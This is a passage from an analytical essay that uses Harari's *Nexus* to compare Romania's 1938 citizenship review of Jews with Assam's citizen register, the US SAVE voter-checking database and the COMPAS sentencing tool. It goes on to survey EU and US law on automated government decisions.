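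Arendt's theory does not fit the Romanian case perfectly. Denationalised Jews in Romania were not wholly outside the law in 1938 and 1939. They could appeal, and one of them took a constitutional case to the Supreme Court. The state also still considered them members of the community when it wanted soldiers. Jews who kept their citizenship lost its protection in 1940. Arendt's theory can accommodate this if membership means that the state actually recognises a person's claims, because a passport is then only evidence of membership. But the line between citizens and stateless people was less sharp in Romania than her starkest passages suggest.

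Harari would probably look for remedies in the design of the system, including who keeps the records, how people can correct them and what happens when they are missing. Such changes might have saved many of the people who filed late. Arendt would probably ask who will defend people when their own state rejects them, a problem that no improvement to the registers could have solved.

### What reviewers made of it

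Steven Poole, reviewing *Nexus* in the Guardian, praised the pages about the grandfather but criticised the book as a whole. Many other reviewers focused on Harari's general method. Daniel Immerwahr, whose Atlantic review The Week quotes, credited Harari with writing well "at the scale of the species" but also saw a "taste for provocative simplifications". The reviewer for The Listener, a New Zealand magazine, was much harsher, complaining of "wild assumptions" and truisms.

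Maria-Alexandra Câmpeanu's *Yuval Noah Harari, Nexus* (2026) reviews the Romanian edition for a history journal in Târgu Mureș, Transylvania. Câmpeanu recommends the book for the questions it raises rather than for new facts. She describes it as an essayistic synthesis, not archival research, and warns that the lack of a systematic bibliography may weaken confidence in the sources. The English paperback has about 70 pages of notes, however, which somewhat qualifies that criticism. Câmpeanu also repeats the common complaint that Harari sacrifices nuance to the story. Her review, written for Romanian historians, does not mention the events of 1938.

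## Whether AI increases the power of records

Chapter 3 of *Nexus* is about paper documents. Harari argues in later chapters that AI is something new, starting from the fact that a document cannot act. Vama's nationality register affected no one until a clerk opened it and a court applied the decree to the names inside.

### What Harari adds about computers

In chapter 6, which SuperSummary describes as an account of how computers differ from printing presses, Harari argues that computers can make decisions and produce ideas by themselves. Earlier networks needed a person between one document and the next, but computers can exchange information and act on it without one. In chapter 7 he adds that computers never stop, whereas the secret police of the twentieth century had agents who slept and analysts who could read only so many reports. In chapter 9 he discusses decisions that nobody can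 explain, because an algorithm may weigh thousands of data points where a judge would weigh a few.

Harari's courtroom example is COMPAS, an American company's program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Stuart Jeffries retells the story in *I, Algorithm*, a review of *Nexus*. Police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis in 2013 after a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but admitted trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison. According to the magazine Reason, Loomis's lawyer argued that Loomis needed access to the company's algorithm to challenge it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016. The court let judges consider COMPAS scores as long as the scores did not determine the sentence, and it required a written warning about the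 tool's limits.

This case supports a narrower claim than Harari's. COMPAS was hard to challenge because its maker treated the formula as a trade secret, and a legislature could change that. Even the developers of a large neural network cannot fully explain a particular output. Outsiders could still test COMPAS by its results. The news organisation ProPublica found that it mislabelled white defendants as low risk more often than black defendants, though the maker disputed the statistics. But Loomis could not learn from such a test why he had received his own score.

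In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about the book, Harari calls AI an alien agent rather than a tool. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, he predicted that AI would take over everything made of words, including laws, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*. He also compared AI systems to immigrants and asked whether countries would recognise them as legal persons. The technology writer Bernard Marr explains that legal personhood would give AI systems rights such as holding property and filing lawsuits.

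Legal personhood seems irrelevant to public administration. The mayors' lists mattered in 1938 because a decree set the consequences for the people on them. A government could give a program's output the same force by ordering its staff to follow it, and the program would not need any rights. Harari's remark about words is more relevant, since a citizenship review consists almost entirely of reading and writing documents, and language models can now do both.

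### How automation could have changed the review

Mayors went through the nationality registers by hand to choose whom to examine. A government with linked databases could produce a national list in an afternoon, and could pick people out by surname or birthplace even if the law named no group. Software can also apply one rule to everyone and produce figures that show auditors which groups it flags most often. An audit would not have helped in Romania, though, because listing only Jews was the policy.

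AI could make the burden of proof heavier, because a government could cheaply demand proof again every year while each person still had to pay for certificates and travel. But AI would also let the state search its own archives before asking anyone for proof. That would make it much easier today to carry out the compromise attributed to Britain in 1938, which put the burden of proof on the state.

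AI could help most with missing records. Handwriting recognition can make scanned registers searchable, and a program could search for one family under several spellings across archives in different countries. It might have flagged the Schwartz and Merdler entries in Vama as probably belonging to one family. It could also misread a name, so somebody would have to check each result against the original page. No program can recover a register that burned. A system that accepted only documents would also have rejected Feivel Laufer, who relied on a former mayor's memory.

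Appeals are an example of what Harari calls self-correcting mechanisms, which institutions use to find and fix their own errors. A language model could have helped people who could not afford a lawyer by translating notices, explaining the deadline and drafting petitions, but it could not have paid the fees or issued the certificates. Automation could weaken appeals if judges defer to an automated score, or if first decisions come much faster than courts can review them.

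### The citizenship register in Assam

Assam, a state in north-east India, re-examined its whole population when it updated a register of citizens first published in 1951. The update was meant to exclude people who had entered illegally from Bangladesh after March 1971. According to the news site Scroll.in, applicants born after the cut-off needed "legacy documents" to show that an ancestor had lived in India before 1971 and "link documents" to show they descended from that ancestor. Bukovina's Jews had to prove something similar about the indigenat.

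The final NRC list of August 2019 left out nearly 2 million of the 33 million applicants, down from some 4 million in the first draft, according to Siddique and Ramachandran (2024). *NRC final list out, excludes over 19 lakh people*, a report by the Indian news agency IANS, gives the exact totals as 31,121,004 included and 1,906,657 excluded, which means about 5.8 per cent of applicants were excluded. The review after the first draft roughly halved the number of people left out.

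Software let applicants search digitised copies of the old register and electoral rolls for an ancestor, and compared the family trees of people who claimed the same ancestor. Officials checked the papers and held hearings, under the supervision of India's Supreme Court. The matching followed rules that people had written, so it was not AI in Harari's sense. Even so, the organisation whose petition had led to the update asked whether the software could handle so much data and whether any outside expert had examined it, according to The Hitavada's *Assam final NRC list released*.

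Searchable archives did not remove the kind of inconsistency found in Vama. Siddique and Ramachandran describe the family of Jainul Biwi, in which the process rejected all but one of her children. The results also did not fit the official suspicion very well. Matters India, a news site, reports that before the final list came out, the state government complained that the draft had excluded a lower percentage of people in districts bordering Bangladesh than elsewhere. The government might have been right that officials had missed illegal migrants there, or the register may have measured who had kept their papers rather than who had crossed the border.

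Exclusion from the list did not by itself make anyone a foreigner. The authorities said people could appeal to a Foreigners Tribunal within 120 days, and Assam planned 400 tribunals for the appeals. If everyone excluded had appealed, each tribunal would have had nearly 4,800 cases. Indian law puts the burden of proof in these tribunals on the person whose citizenship is in question.

The tribunals' other cases suggest how such appeals can go wrong. IANS's *SC Sets Aside Foreigner Declarations in 24 Assam Cases* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Supreme Court set aside declarations that tribunals had made in people's absence. The court ruled that an absence did not excuse a tribunal from "objective consideration and meaningful adjudication", and it ordered new hearings. Many of those affected had missed their hearings because of illness, poverty, illiteracy or confusion about the process,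 according to Hindustan Times' *A second chance for 27 Assam residents declared foreigners* (2026). Some of the cases came from an older kind of tribunal, so they do not directly test the register. But the people who lost by default in Romania had similar problems, and a plain-language reminder might have helped some people in both groups.

A new hearing can change the result. Hindustan Times' *Assam tribunal declares 5 family members Indians; categorises 6th ‘Streamline Foreigner’* (2026) describes six relatives whom a tribunal declared foreigners in May 2022. In 2026, a tribunal recognised five of them as Indian.

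Linked databases could also have spread the effects of exclusion beyond Assam. LSE's *A new layer of exclusion* (2019) cites a press report in which a senior official said the government would flag the biometric data of people who could not prove their citizenship. They would then be unable to get Aadhaar, the national identity number, anywhere in India. By contrast, a Jew whom the court in Vama had struck off could have moved to a town where nobody had seen the list.

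### The SAVE database in the United States

SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) began in the 1980s as a way to check the immigration status of people applying for public benefits. Election officials rarely used it. Friedman and Orey (2026) explain in *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* that it charged for each query, checked one person at a time and required an immigration number that election offices seldom had. In 2025 the government dropped the fee, allowed bulk uploads and connected SAVE to Social Security records. A privacy assessment by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2025) lists these changes and notes that the Social Security numbers may include those of US-born citizens.

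A bulk check works like this, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026):

1. A state or local agency uploads identifying details such as names, dates of birth and full or partial Social Security numbers.
2. SAVE sends them to the Social Security Administration, which searches its databases for a match.
3. The result comes back through DHS, and SAVE either confirms that the person is a citizen or requests more information.
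4. If SAVE cannot confirm it, the agency must contact the person and ask for proof.

The second and third steps are a working example of the chains between computers that Harari describes, but they use record matching, not AI. DHS staff can research a case when the automatic search fails, and state and local officials decide what happens to the voter's registration.

The government told the court that SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). In Texas, it flagged 2,724 of 18 million. Friedman and Orey report that Utah's audit of more than 2 million records found 27 noncitizens and another 25 likely noncitizens.

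The state therefore found the evidence itself for more than 99.9 per cent of these voters and asked them for nothing. This is an improvement on Romania, where everyone on the list had to bring papers. The burden fell on the few people whom SAVE could not confirm. Friedman and Orey's organisation, the Bipartisan Policy Center, studied four jurisdictions with detailed data and found that at least one in five of those flagged were citizens. News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026) puts the share at 22 per cent. If that held nationally, SAVE would have wrongly flagged about 6,300 people, though four jurisdictions may not be typical. According to Nissenbaum's *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (2026), the Center concluded that SAVE performs poorly as the only check on citizenship but is useful as a first screen.

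The errors mostly come from gaps in the records. ProPublica reports that Social Security data is often out of date for immigrants who later became citizens. One voter in the Supreme Court case, a naturalised citizen living in Louisiana, has a Social Security record that does not show her citizenship. The Washington Times (2026) also identifies people who were born abroad as citizens but never obtained an official record of their citizenship. They resemble the Romanian Jews who had a good claim to citizenship but had never collected the papers.

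Human checks help, but agencies do not always complete them. The federal housing department cited an error rate of 1 per cent for SAVE. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, EPIC (2026), one of the organisations suing over the system, objected that this rate covered only cases that staff had researched by hand, and that most agencies did not complete this step. In a complaint published by the League of Women Voters (2026), the plaintiffs also allege that Texas wrongly removed some citizens from its voter rolls.

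A letter from the Office of Senator Padilla (2026) describes a whistleblower's claim that immigration officers had to investigate 40 suspected unlawful voters a day, or about 12 minutes each, and accept the data they received as accurate. If this is true, the officers had little chance of catching a mistake in the database.

### Whether these harms need AI

Neither Assam nor SAVE depended on AI, and Romania carried out its review with typewriters. Romania automatically penalised people who filed nothing, so no official had to consider their cases. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that Harari's warning is about governments and databases, and that AI adds little.

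The usual reply is that scale, speed and opacity change the harm. The three cases support this only in part.

| | Romania, 1938–39 | Assam, final list 2019 | SAVE, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People checked | 617,396 | about 33 million | over 65 million |
| Not confirmed as citizens | 225,222 | 1,906,657 | 28,635 |
| Share | 36.48% | 5.8% | 0.04% |
| Immediate result | Loss of citizenship | Omission from the register | Request for proof |

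SAVE checked about a hundred times as many people as Romania did, in less time, and failed to confirm a far smaller share of them. A larger and faster system therefore need not exclude more people, although these shares do not measure accuracy, because the populations and the stages of the process differ. The rule for handling missing evidence probably matters more than the technology.

Speed changes how errors spread. In Romania each town hall made its own mistakes, whereas one outdated field in a national database can affect naturalised citizens in every state at once. Correcting that field would also help them all at once. The danger is greatest when a system can reject people much faster than anyone can hear their appeals, as the figures for Assam's tribunals suggest.

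The argument about opacity is the weakest part of the reply in these cases. The rules in Assam and in SAVE were simple enough to explain, and officials could have published the information the public lacked. The plaintiffs complained, for example, that the government had not released SAVE's error rate. But AI that judged whole files could reject someone's evidence and give a fluent explanation that did not reflect how it had reached the decision. The person would then be appealing against the wrong reason.

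AI would also remove a practical limit on reviews like Romania's, the labour of reading the files, so a government could repeat them every year. It would no longer depend on clerks, who might take bribes or quietly help a neighbour. Harari's argument is strongest here, although no country in these examples has used AI this way.

### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Under its General Data Protection Regulation, people have the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects. A state can authorise such decisions by law if it provides safeguards. The rule can apply even when an official signs the decision, since the EU's highest court held in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. People can also have inaccurate data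 corrected and incomplete data completed.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in policing, courts, migration and public benefits. Providers must manage risks, test the quality of their data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. Public bodies that use such a system must assign trained staff to oversee it and, in many cases, assess its effects on fundamental rights beforehand. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions about them. The EU has postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for these uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

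Even then, the Act might not cover a citizenship review. Its list of high-risk uses names applications for asylum, visas and residence permits, but not decisions on citizenship. The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably would not cover systems like SAVE.

The United States has no general federal law on automated public decisions. In June 2026 a district judge blocked the expanded version of SAVE for violating privacy and administrative law. The Supreme Court let it resume on 25 September while the case continues, reasoning that a 1996 immigration law probably permits the data sharing. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, saying that the majority had not considered the harm to voters, according to NPR. Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters within 90 days of a federal election, but the administration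 argues that the ban does not protect noncitizens who registered improperly.

These laws mostly regulate how a state handles data and reaches a decision, and do not generally stop it from putting the burden of proof on the individual. A government could test its software, train its staff and explain every result, and still require people to prove their citizenship with a grandparent's papers.
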